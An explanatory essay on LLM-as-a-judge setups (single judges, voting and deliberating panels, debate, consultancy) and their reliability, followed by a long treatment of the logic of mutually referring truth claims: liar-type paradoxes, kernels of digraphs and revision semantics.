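# How reliable are AI systems as judges of each other's claims?

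## How do AI systems judge each other's claims, and what makes a verdict reliable?

An AI judge is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, that gives a verdict on something another system or a person has written. The verdict may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two or more answers. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human graders are slow and costly, as Yu (2025) recounts in *When AIs Judge AIs*, and because automatic measures that count the words a text shares with a reference answer often match human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks.

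Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a formula:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material being judged, and C is its context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and perhaps an earlier conversation. ⊕ joins them into one prompt, and P_LLM is the probability distribution from which the model draws E, the text of its verdict. The verdict depends on C as well as x, so rewording an instruction can change it. Since the model draws from a distribution, the same prompt can also yield different verdicts on different runs. No term in the formula represents the facts that make x true or false. Those facts can affect the verdict only if the model learned them in training or somebody puts them in the prompt.

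### One claim under five arrangements

Suppose an AI system claims that the Concorde that crashed near Paris in 2000 was on a test flight. The claim is false, because the aircraft was on a commercial flight carrying passengers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give these two rival answers as an example of the questions they put to human and AI judges.

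The simplest arrangement is a single judge that reads the question and the claim, then accepts or rejects the claim based on the information it already has. Nobody argues for or against the claim, and whoever set up the judge treats its verdict as final.

In a voting panel, several judges assess the same claim without seeing each other's answers, and a counting rule combines their votes into a verdict. In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), the panel consists of three small models and accepts a claim when at least two of them do. Other panels give some votes more weight.

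In a deliberating panel, the judges vote and then read one another's verdicts and reasons. They can then change their votes, and this can repeat for several rounds before the final count. Yu describes ChatEval, a system in which each model plays a different character, so that one might look at factual accuracy and another at style. Much of the literature also calls this kind of group discussion "debate", which causes confusion because the models in the discussion decide the verdict themselves, with no outside judge.

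In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, here commercial flight and test flight, and a judge, human or AI, reads the exchange and picks one. Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and gave each three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote each round at the same time, so each saw only the other's earlier turns and neither had the advantage of speaking last. The hope is that an opponent will expose a false answer that the judge could not have recognized as false alone.

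Experiments differ widely in what the judge can see. In some, the debaters have read a document that the judge has not, and the judge depends on what they quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead gives the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. It also changes the roles so that neither model has to defend an answer it would reject. One model writes the solution, and a critic then says whether it agrees.

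In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it before deciding. The consultant in the Concorde case may be arguing for the test flight only because the experimenters told it to, and there is no second speaker to warn the judge of that. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for measuring what an opponent adds. But requiring the consultant to defend a falsehood can make consultancy seem worse than it would be in use, so Elasky and colleagues let the consultant argue for its own solution. They also leave out the judge's questions.

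### Where the verdicts go

Developers first used AI judges to evaluate which of two models gives better answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls AI judging the dominant method for evaluating language models and points to hundreds of documented systems in commercial use.

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards what scored well. A program can check most code and arithmetic, so those tasks need no judge. For tasks that are hard to verify, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the model being trained as the judge, scoring answers against written criteria. The developers train its judging along with its answering. Errors in these verdicts do lasting damage, and wrong acceptances do more than wrong rejections. Elasky and colleagues point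 out that a wrongly accepted answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, while a wrongly rejected one only withholds a reward.

A newer use is checking the work of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every code change proposed at the company. Some agents look for bugs in parallel, a further check filters out false alarms, and a person still approves the change. The share of changes that drew substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The last figure doesn't account for bugs that all the agents missed.

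### Four properties under one word

Gu and colleagues define a reliable evaluation as one designed for consistency, robustness and alignment with human judgment. Most writers use "reliable" in a similarly broad way, which obscures the fact that it covers four properties, and that an evaluation can have some of them without the others.

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same case again, either unchanged or presented differently, for instance with the two answers swapped. A judge can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Norman and colleagues found two models in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdicts on a rerun but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt.

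A judge is biased if something irrelevant to the correctness of an answer systematically affects its verdicts. A consistent judge can still be biased. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer will return the same verdict on every run, whichever answer comes first, but it is biased because length has no bearing on which answer is correct. A judge that flips a coin is unbiased, even though its verdicts change from run to run.

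A verdict is correct if it matches the facts, and neither of the other properties guarantees this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the substance alone and how often it changes its verdict when an edit alters the substance. A high first rate doesn't guarantee a high second rate, since a judge that accepts everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. In the paper's tests on overstated scientific claims, judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the substance.

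The fourth property applies to panels. A panel has settled when further rounds no longer change its verdict, but this does not show that the judges have worked out whether the claim is true. In an invented example, three judges consider the claim that the Concorde was on a test flight. After each round, every judge looks at all three verdicts and adopts the majority's.

| Round | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
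|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | reject |
| 2 | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | accept | accept | accept |

The panel settles unanimously on a falsehood in the second round, and it does the same when run again from the same opening votes, so the result is repeatable. If two of the judges had begun by rejecting the claim, the same procedure would have settled on the truth. The outcome depends entirely on the opening votes. Some panels never settle, because two judges who start on opposite sides and each adopt the other's last verdict will keep swapping verdicts forever.

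AI judges can all agree on a wrong answer. Zhou and Lin use the term "false consensus" for cases where every judge accepts the same false claim, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor". This can happen without any discussion between the judges, because models with similar gaps in their knowledge make the same mistakes separately. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is worth roughly two independent votes. A common safeguard is to escalate cases on which judges disagree, but this cannot catch an error they all share. In Zhou and Lin's tests, the unanimous false acceptances disappeared when the same three judges received a trusted reference along with each claim.

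### Agreement with people, accuracy against an answer

Researchers often test an AI judge by measuring how frequently its verdicts agree with those of human raters. Sometimes they instead measure its accuracy against answers already known to be right. A report that an AI judge is "85 percent reliable" can refer to either measure.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on MT-Bench, which measures how often a model picks whichever of two answers human experts preferred, and JudgeBench, which measures how often it picks the objectively correct one. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human choice 84.8 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, 84.1 percent. Those scores alone would favor choosing the cheaper model, but on JudgeBench Claude scored 95.6 percent and Llama 66.4 percent.

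One reason agreement conceals so much is chance. If a judge and a human rater each accept nine claims in ten at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, takes this out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect from chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by this measure, had a raw agreement of 84.9 percent and a kappa of 0.51.

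Another reason is that human raters respond partly to surface form. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that reads only the surface form of two answers, and it matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with human raters much of the time without weighing the content.

People do not always agree with one another either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three human annotators and three AI judges rated how comprehensively models had reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Each AI judge correlated only weakly with the human average. The paper concludes that the AI judges share their own pattern of rating and cannot replace people. That seems right, but the average of three people who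 barely agree is an unreliable standard, so a weak correlation with it does not show that the AI judges were wrong.

Human preference may be the only standard for questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better, but questions about the Concorde have factual answers. Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know about. Before any debate, their human judges picked the right answer 41.3 percent of the time, so an AI judge that always agreed with them would have been wrong more often than right.

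### When the claims are about other claims

The Concorde claim is about an aircraft, but when AI systems grade each other, many of the claims are about other claims. A truth ascription is a statement that calls another statement true or false. Some truth ascriptions repeat the other statement, as in "It is true that the aircraft was on a commercial flight", where "it is true that" can be dropped without much loss. Others only refer to it, as in "B's answer is wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) calls this second type opaque, and to assess the example you have to find out what B's answer was. The same principle, the equivalence schema, applies to both types: a statement that p is true if, and only if, p.

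AI systems that grade each other produce many opaque ascriptions, such as "B's answer is wrong." For example, model B says that the Concorde was on a test flight, and model A says that B's answer is wrong. B replies that A's criticism is wrong. B's reply is true only if A's criticism is false, which requires B's answer to be true, which in turn requires the Concorde to have been on a test flight. It was not, so B's answer is false, A's criticism is true and B's reply is false. The truth of all three statements depends on a fact about the aircraft. The philosopher Saul Kripke calls statements of this kind grounded, meaning that their truth value traces back to facts that are not about truth.

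Accusations may be grounded even when they refer to each other. In an example from Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean, so each charge covers the other. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate elsewhere, Nixon's charge is false, whether or not Dean's is true. If all Nixon's other remarks on the subject are false too, Dean's charge is then true. To work this out, we need to know what else the two men said about Watergate, not just how the charges are worded.

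Sometimes two verdicts about each other can't be settled consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes a brother and sister, Max and Agnes. Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. If Max is right, then Agnes is right too, which means Max is not right. If Max is not right, then Agnes is right, which means Max is right after all. The same contradiction could arise between a model that says its critic's verdict is true and a critic whose verdict is that the model's claim is not true.

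## When can statements about each other's truth all be given a consistent verdict?

Suppose Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. No judge can mark both claims true or false without contradiction. If Max had instead called Agnes's claim untrue, a judge could consistently mark one claim true and the other false. Logicians have worked out which patterns of accusation and endorsement allow a consistent assignment, meaning a choice of true or false for every statement such that each one is true exactly when things are as it describes. The theory used here considers all the statements at once and allows only two values, so "false" and "not true" mean the same thing. Revision semantics, by contrast, starts from a guess and recomputes the values step by step.

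### Four small patterns

Löwe's *Revision Forever!* uses a notation from the logician Haim Gaifman that makes the patterns easy to compare. Each statement has a number, p₀ stands for "statement 0 is true", and ¬ means "not". The clause 0: ¬p₁ therefore means that statement 0 is "statement 1 is not true". An assignment of truth values is consistent if every statement has the same value as the expression after its colon.

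| Pattern | Clauses | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Liar ("This sentence is false") | 0: ¬p₀ | none |
| Truth-teller ("This sentence is true") | 0: p₀ | two: true, or false |
| Mutual denial (each speaker calls the other false) | 0: ¬p₁ and 1: ¬p₀ | two: only 0 is true, or only 1 is true |
| Mixed pair (one calls the other false, the other calls the first true) | 0: ¬p₁ and 1: p₀ | none |

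The liar ("This statement is false") has no consistent verdict, because it would be false if it were true and true if it were false. The truth-teller ("This statement is true") can consistently be given either value, because assuming either one implies only that same value. In mutual denial, both statements can't be true, since each denies the other, and both can't be false, since each denial would then be correct. One must therefore be true and the other false, and either can be the true one.

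The mixed pair has no consistent assignment because it follows the same pattern as Max and Agnes, where Agnes makes statement 0 and Max makes statement 1.

Self-reference alone does not rule out a consistent verdict. Löwe points out that "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. Circular statements about truth can also have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. Suppose one speaker says "At least one of our two statements is false" and the other says "Both of our statements are false". If the second statement were true, it would have to be false, so it must be false. The first statement is therefore true.

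### No assignment, or too many

Rabern, Rabern and Macauley (2013), in *Dangerous Reference Graphs and Semantic Paradoxes*, call a set of statements paradoxical if it has no consistent assignment of truth values and "hypodoxical" if it has more than one. The liar and the mixed pair are paradoxical. The truth-teller and mutual denial are hypodoxical, and nothing determines which of their consistent assignments is correct.

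If two speakers each say that the other's statement is false, consistency requires one to be right and the other wrong. But both say the same thing about each other, so any reason for siding with one is an equally good reason for siding with the other. The medieval philosopher John Buridan discussed this puzzle, and Roy Sorensen later named it the no-no paradox.

Woodbridge and Armour-Garb (2005), in *Semantic Pathology and the Open Pair*, discuss three replies. Laurence Goldstein argues that if the statements had truth values, the values would have to differ for consistency and match for symmetry, so he concludes that they have none. Sorensen rejects the symmetry requirement and holds that one statement is true and the other false. On his view, nothing in the world makes the true one true, so nobody can find out which it is. Graham Priest, who holds that some contradictions are true, finds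 it less objectionable to call each statement both true and false than to treat symmetrical statements differently.

Woodbridge and Armour-Garb answer Goldstein and Priest with a pair of statements that is not symmetric but raises the same puzzle. One speaker says "Y is false", and Y is the statement "If Y is false, then the first speaker's statement is false". There are still exactly two consistent assignments, one in which only the first statement is true and one in which only Y is true. The second half of Goldstein's argument that such statements lack truth values no longer applies. Priest could still call each statement both true and false, but he could also give them different values, and he has no reason to prefer either option. In reply to Sorensen, they construct a more complex pair in which something must make the true statement true, although nothing determines which statement that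 is.

If symmetry was never meant to explain every case, the objection to Goldstein and Priest seems to me only partly right. But all sides agree on the point that matters for judging, which is that when two speakers only deny each other's statements, there is no reason to believe either of them. A judge with no other evidence can reach a consistent verdict only by choosing arbitrarily.

### Statements as points, verdicts as kernels

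Trying out every assignment soon becomes impractical, because thirty statements have more than a billion. A diagram helps. Draw each statement as a point, with an arrow to every statement it calls false. A point with several arrows stands for the claim that all of its targets are false. Dyrkolbotn, Claude Fable 5.2 and Walicki (2026), in *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect*, write the condition on each point v as

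p_v ↔ ⋀ ¬p_w, for all w with v → w

which means that v is true if, and only if, every w that v points to is false.

The search for an assignment then becomes a search for a certain set of points, which mathematicians call a kernel. As Langlois and Meunier (2025), in *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs*, define it, a kernel meets two conditions:

- No arrow runs from one member of the set to another.
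- Every point outside the set has an arrow to at least one member.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the idea to analyze games. The philosopher Roy Cook showed that it also applies to statements that call each other false, and Rabern and colleagues give a proof.

If K is the set of true statements in a consistent assignment, then everything a member of K points to is false and so lies outside K, which gives the first condition. A statement outside K is false, so it must point to at least one true statement, which gives the second. Conversely, given a kernel, we can mark its members true and everything else false. Members then point only to false statements, and each non-member points to at least one true statement, so the assignment is consistent. Kernels and consistent assignments therefore match one to one.

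Two statements that deny each other are two points with an arrow each way, and either point alone is a kernel. The liar is a single point with an arrow to itself, and it has no kernel. The point cannot be in a kernel, because no arrow may run from a member to a member, including itself. It cannot be outside one either, because every outside point needs an arrow to a member, and its only arrow leads back to itself.

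A plain factual statement such as "I am wearing a hat" calls nothing false, so it has no outgoing arrows, and the second condition forces it into every kernel even if it is false. Bodanza (2020), in *On abstract F-systems*, exempts such statements from the second condition, so that each may be in the set or outside it, depending on the facts. Another solution is to keep the definition of a kernel and give each false factual statement an arrow to a true one.

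Arrows only express "false", so an endorsement needs an extra point. Walicki and Dyrkolbotn (2019) use such helper points in *Paraconsistency, resolution and relevance*. An endorsement of B's statement becomes one arrow to a helper and another from the helper to B's statement. The helper is true exactly when B's statement is false, so calling the helper false amounts to calling B's statement true. The mixed pair becomes a loop of three arrows, and the truth-teller a loop of two.

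### The even-number rule

Suppose several speakers stand in a ring, and each makes a single statement, calling the next speaker's statement either true or false. The statements can all be given consistent verdicts only if an even number of speakers say "false".

To see why, we can assign a truth value to the first statement and follow the ring around. If a speaker calls the next statement true, it must have the same value as the speaker's own statement; if the speaker calls it false, the value flips. When we return to the first statement, we must get the value we started with, which happens exactly when the number of flips is even.

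If the number of "false" claims is even, both starting values work, so there are two consistent assignments, each with every verdict the reverse of the other's. *Curry paradox cycles* gives the same result for rings in which every claim is "false", with no consistent assignments for odd lengths and two for even ones. The four small patterns also follow the rule. The liar and the mixed pair contain one "false" each, so they have no consistent assignment. The truth-teller contains none and mutual denial contains two, so each of them has two consistent assignments.

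A ring on its own can therefore never have exactly one solution, no matter how many speakers it has or how many of them endorse one another. A unique verdict requires something outside the ring.

### Beyond single rings

Real exchanges are messier, since one speaker may call several others' statements false and rings may overlap. Richardson's theorem still guarantees a kernel if the diagram is finite and has no odd cycle. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice, and it is odd if it has an odd number of arrows.

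The finite version has a proof that also gives a method for finding the verdicts:

1. Find a group of points that can all reach one another along the arrows and that has no arrow leading out of it. Every finite diagram contains such a group, though it may be a single point.
2. If the group is a single point, it has no arrows, since an arrow to itself would be an odd cycle. Mark it true.
3. If the group is larger, pick one of its points and colour the others according to whether a route from it takes an even or an odd number of steps. Two routes to the same point cannot disagree, because one of them, joined to a route back, would then make a round trip of odd length, and every such trip contains an odd cycle. Each arrow therefore joins two different colours. Mark one colour true and the other false.
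4. Mark false every statement outside the group that points to a true one. Set aside everything marked so far and start again with the rest.

The statements left after the fourth step may still point to marked statements, but only to false ones, so those arrows don't prevent the remaining statements from being true. Each round marks at least one statement, and the process ends with a verdict on all of them.

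A diagram with an odd cycle may still have a kernel, so the converse of the theorem is false. Langlois and Meunier discuss a stronger theorem, by Hortensia Galeana-Sánchez and Víctor Neumann-Lara, that guarantees a kernel despite odd cycles if those cycles have enough shortcuts across them. For example, suppose A says that B is false, B says that A and C are both false, and C says that A and B are both false. The arrows from A to B to C and back to A form an odd cycle, yet the verdicts are consistent if only A is true or if only B is true.

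Probably no quick test works for every diagram. Langlois and Meunier note that deciding whether a kernel exists is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in all cases. This matters little for three speakers but could matter for thousands of statements with many odd cycles among them.

The same mathematics appears in AI research on argument. An argumentation framework is a diagram of arguments and the attacks between them. Bodanza treats these frameworks as a special case of systems of statements about each other's falsity. An argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, much as a statement is true if all its targets are false, except that the arrows point in the opposite direction.

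A contradiction among some statements in an exchange need not prevent a verdict on others. Researchers on argumentation often look for a verdict on only some of the arguments. They call a set of arguments admissible if its members do not attack one another and can together answer every attack from outside. The counterpart for statements is an assignment of true or false to some of them that holds whatever verdicts the rest receive. Suppose D calls two statements false, one of which is plainly true and the other part of an odd ring. D is wrong about the first, so D's statement is false whatever the verdict on the second.

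### A paradox without a ring

With infinitely many statements, contradiction is possible even if no chain of references returns to its start. In a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, each speaker in an endless line says that every later speaker's statement is false.

If one of the statements is true, all the later ones are false, including the next one. But if the next one is false, some statement after it must be true, which is a contradiction. So no statement in the line can be true. But then the first speaker was right to call all the later statements false, so the first statement is true.

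According to Walicki's *Kernels of digraphs with finitely many ends*, Richardson's theorem holds for an infinite diagram if every point has only finitely many neighbours or if the diagram contains no endless path. Yablo's line meets neither condition, since each speaker refers to infinitely many others and the line never ends.

A paper by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, whose second author is an AI model made by Anthropic, shows that the difference between odd and even matters here too. In its variant, each speaker calls false only the later statements an odd number of places away. If the speakers are numbered from zero, the even-numbered statements can all be true and the odd-numbered ones all false, even though every speaker still refers to infinitely many others. The original line is paradoxical because a speaker can reach a later one by routes of both odd and even length.

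They prove that a large class of infinite diagrams without this feature has kernels, and they checked the proof with the program Lean. There is still no full description of the patterns that can produce a paradox. Beringer (2025), in *Reference patterns of semantic paradoxes and the problem of their graph-theoretic characterization*, shows that three proposed criteria are sufficient, but proves one of them necessary only under extra assumptions. For a finite group of speakers making finitely many statements, however, only an odd cycle can prevent a consistent verdict.

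### When the facts create the paradox

So far, the wording of the statements has determined whether a consistent assignment exists. In ordinary speech, people mix claims about truth with claims about the world, so the answer can also depend on the facts.

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, are reviewing a scientific study. A says, "The sample size was 40 and B's statement is false." B says that C's statement is false, and C says that A's statement is false.

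If the sample was not 40, the first half of A's statement is wrong, so the whole statement is false whether or not B's statement is true. C called A's statement false, so C's statement is true. B called C's statement false, so B's statement is false. These are the only consistent verdicts. All three statements are grounded, because their truth values ultimately depend on the size of the sample.

If the sample was 40, the first half of A's statement is correct, so the whole statement is true exactly when its second half is. If A's statement is true, then B's is false, so C's is true, so A's is false. If A's statement is false, then C's is true, so B's is false, which makes both halves of A's statement correct and the statement true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the three statements have no consistent assignment, as in a ring with three "false" claims.

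In the diagram, A has an arrow to B's statement and another to the statement "The sample was not 40". If the sample was not 40, A's statement is false and the ring causes no contradiction. If the sample was 40, A is right about it, but the second arrow then has no effect and the remaining odd ring produces a contradiction. A fact-checker who confirmed the number would therefore rule out the only consistent set of verdicts.

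It is hard to say which statement causes the inconsistency. Walicki and Dyrkolbotn discuss a shorter example, "This statement is false and the sun is a star", which is paradoxical only because the sun is a star. If the second half were "the sun is not a star", the statement would simply be false. They argue that the fact is as much a part of the paradox as the self-reference, since removing either would remove the paradox. Likewise, the statements in the review would be consistent if the sample size were different or if any one of the three accusations were withdrawn.

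A judge could also split A's statement in two and mark "The sample was 40" true on its own. To judge the other claims, the judge would still have to find out which part of A's statement C was disputing. If C meant A's remark about B, the odd ring remains and those claims have no consistent verdict. If C meant the sample size, C is wrong, B is right and A's remark about B is false.

Kripke made the general point with an example from the Watergate scandal. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally we would check this by counting the true and false ones. To put numbers on the example, suppose Nixon made eleven assertions. Five are true, five are false, and the eleventh is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Jones has said nothing else about Watergate.

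The eleventh assertion, Nixon's remark about Jones, now decides whether Jones is right. If it is false, six of the eleven are false, so Jones is right, which makes the remark true. If it is true, only five are false, so Jones is wrong, which makes the remark false. Jones has in effect called Nixon's remark false, and Nixon has called Jones's true, so they form the mixed pair. If one of Nixon's five true assertions had been false, six would have been false without counting the eleventh, and both Jones's claim and Nixon's remark about him would have been true.

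The wording of "most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" doesn't reveal that the sentence can be paradoxical. Kripke concludes that no "sieve" can separate paradoxical sentences from harmless ones by their form or meaning. Anyone who talks about truth risks paradox if the facts are unfavorable, and Jones and Nixon could create one without knowing it.

Kripke also recounts a story in which Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer could be true only if it was itself false, so it was a liar sentence rather than a simple falsehood.

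An older remedy, the logician Alfred Tarski's hierarchy, prevents circular references by giving each statement a level and letting it call only lower-level statements true or false. Kripke objects that speakers usually can't tell how high a level they need, because they don't know what the other person has said about whom. Dean and Nixon also each intend their charge to cover the other's, which the hierarchy rules out because each charge would need a higher level than the other.

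Taking turns guarantees such an order if each speaker comments only on particular statements already made. Saying "Everything B says is false" removes that guarantee, because the claim also covers whatever B says next.

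## How does revision semantics reach a verdict from a starting guess?

A search for consistent assignments finds none for the liar and two for the truth-teller. Revision semantics instead follows the reasoning from a guess about which statements are true. We work out what values the statements would have if the guess were right, replace the guess with those values, and repeat. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the method independently, and both published it in 1982. Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave it its standard form in their 1993 book, *The Revision Theory of Truth*.

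### A definition that uses the word it defines

The equivalence schema (a statement that p is true if, and only if, p) has one instance for each statement. Logicians call these instances T-biconditionals. Gupta and Belnap read each of them as part of the definition of "true":

"A" is true =df A

Here =df means "by definition". A may itself contain the word "true". If A is "B's answer is true", nobody can apply the definition without already knowing whether B's answer is true. In *Reply to Robert Koons*, Gupta and Belnap (1994) accept this circularity and say the main thesis of their book is that truth is a circular concept.

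A circular definition cannot pick out the true statements from nothing, but it can tell us what to do with a guess. Gupta and Belnap call the guess a hypothesis. It assigns true or false to every statement, and the revision rule turns each hypothesis into the next:

hₙ₊₁(S) = Val_{M+hₙ}(S)

M stands for the facts about the world, which stay the same. M + hₙ adds the assumption that "true" applies to exactly the statements that hₙ marks true. Val is the ordinary truth value of S under that assumption. A series of hypotheses produced this way is called a revision sequence.

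| Statement | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | T | F | T | F | T |
| Liar | F | T | F | T | F |
| Truth-teller | T | T | T | T | T |
| Truth-teller | F | F | F | F | F |

Each revision reverses the liar's value, while the truth-teller keeps whatever value we gave it.

The liar's T-biconditional would be a contradiction if it were an ordinary equivalence, because the liar would then be true if, and only if, it is not. Revision semantics treats the biconditional as a definition that links the old hypothesis to the new one, so the liar is never both true and not true under a single hypothesis. Gupta and Standefer later refined this reading in *Conditionals in Theories of Truth*, arguing that the step from A to "A is true" and the step back need two different kinds of "if", each with its own logic.

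A statement is stable in a revision sequence if it keeps one truth value from some stage onwards. It is categorically true if it is stably true in every revision sequence, whatever the starting hypothesis, and categorically false if it is stably false in every one. The liar is never stable. The truth-teller is always stable but not categorical, since its value depends on the starting hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, this is quite different from calling the truth-teller neither true nor false. The theory only describes what happens to each guess about it.

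Plain factual statements get the right value after one revision, even if the starting guess was wrong. In the earlier exchange about the Concorde, B's answer has the right value after one revision, A's criticism of it after two and B's reply to the criticism after three. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) recounts a more general result from Gupta's *Truth and paradox* (1982), that every starting guess leads to the same consistent assignment if statements can be named only by quoting them. A quotation is always shorter than the statement that contains it, so a chain of quotations cannot loop.

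### Revising together or in turn

The revision rule recomputes every value at once, which makes a big difference when two speakers, A and B, call each other's statements false. In the table, the first letter is the value of A's statement and the second is the value of B's.

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T | F, F | T, T | F, F |
| F, F | T, T | F, F | T, T |
| T, F | T, F | T, F | T, F |
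| F, T | F, T | F, T | F, T |

If the starting guess makes one statement true and the other false, revision changes nothing. If it gives both the same value, they both flip at every step forever, because each is revised using the other's current value, which changes in the same step.

Now suppose we mark both statements true and revise them one at a time, starting with A's. B's statement is marked true, so A's denial of it becomes false. B's denial of A's statement is then correct, so it stays true, and the values never change again. If we had started with B's statement, A's would have ended up true and B's false. Revising in turn therefore stops the flipping, but the verdict depends on which statement we revise first.

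Revising in turn does not help with every pattern. In the mixed pair of one denial and one endorsement, the values run through all four combinations and return to the start, whether we revise in turn or all at once. Löwe proves that revising all at once leaves a hypothesis unchanged exactly when the hypothesis is a consistent assignment. The same holds for revising in turn, because if no single revision would change anything, revising everything at once wouldn't either. Neither method can therefore settle on values for a paradoxical set of statements.

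Löwe also adds two observers to the mutual deniers, A and B. The first observer says "Exactly one of A's and B's statements is true", and the second says "Exactly one of the other three statements is true". Most people would reason that A and B can't both be right or both be wrong, so the first observer is right. They would then conclude that the second observer is wrong, because two of the other three statements are true.

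Revising every statement at once makes the second observer wrong whatever the starting guess. If A's and B's statements have different truth values, the first observer is right and two of the three statements are true. If A's and B's statements switch between true and false together, the first observer is wrong and the number of true statements alternates between none and two. But this means the verdict on the first observer depends on the starting guess, and the reason for thinking the second observer wrong was that the first was right.

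### Gupta's puzzle

Gupta describes a puzzle in which circular statements have an obvious verdict. Speaker A makes three plainly false statements, such as "Two plus two is five", and then adds "Everything B says is true" and "Something B says is not true". Speaker B makes some plainly true statements and adds, "At most one thing A says is true."

A's endorsement and accusation contradict each other, so at most one of them is true. A's other three statements are false, so B is right that at most one thing A says is true. Everything else B says is also true, so A's endorsement is true and the accusation is false.

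This reasoning seems sound, though the statements are circular because the endorsement and the accusation depend on B's count, which in turn depends on them. The table lists the values of the endorsement, the accusation and the count, in that order. It starts after the plain statements have been marked correctly.

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | T, F, F | F, T, T | T, F, T |
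| T, T, F | F, T, F | F, T, T | T, F, T |
| T, F, T | T, F, T | T, F, T | T, F, T |
| T, F, F | F, T, T | T, F, T | T, F, T |
| F, T, T | T, F, T | T, F, T | T, F, T |
| F, T, F | F, T, T | T, F, T | T, F, T |
| F, F, T | T, F, T | T, F, T | T, F, T |
| F, F, F | F, T, T | T, F, T | T, F, T |

Every start reaches the intuitive verdict by the third step, for the following reasons:

1. We evaluate the endorsement and the accusation against the same hypothesis, and one is the denial of the other, so the first revision makes exactly one of them true.
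2. A now has three false statements and one true one among the remaining two, so the second revision makes B's count true.
3. All of B's statements are now marked true, so the third revision makes the endorsement true and the accusation false. Later revisions change nothing.

A starting guess that gets the plain statements wrong doesn't change the verdict, because the first revision corrects their values before the second step uses them. The endorsement and the count are categorically true, and the accusation is categorically false.

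Hodges (2003), in *Denotation version of Gupta's puzzle*, carries the same structure over to numbers. Five brothers each name one. Albert says "seven" and David says "ninety-nine". Bertrand names the sum of David's and Ethelred's numbers, Charles names ten minus that sum, and Ethelred names the sum of Albert's, Bertrand's and Charles's. We can guess zero for all five and revise:

| Step | Albert | Bertrand | Charles | David | Ethelred |
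|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 99 | −89 | 99 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 116 | −106 | 99 | 17 |

Another revision leaves the last row unchanged, and no other guess stays the same when revised. Bertrand's and Charles's numbers add up to ten after the first revision, whatever the guess, much as A's endorsement and accusation always end up with opposite values. Hodges thinks the brothers really do name these numbers. He also notes that many theories of truth treat the circular statements in a puzzle like Gupta's the same way as the liar.

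### Why Kripke's method leaves gaps

One such theory is a version of Kripke's. Kripke also assigns truth values in stages, but begins with no values at all instead of a guess. The usual rules for calculating with missing values come from the logician Stephen Kleene, and logicians call them the strong Kleene scheme:

- "Not A" has no value if A has none.
- "A and B" is false as soon as one part is false, and true only once both parts are true.
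- "A or B" is true as soon as one part is true, and false only once both parts are false.
- "Everything B says is true" works like a long "and" that covers all of B's statements.

Plain statements get their values first, then statements about those, and so on. No stage takes a value away. Eventually a stage adds no new values, and Kripke calls the result the least fixed point. Statements that have a value there are grounded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, Kripke regards the rest as lacking a truth value rather than as having a third value, "neither."

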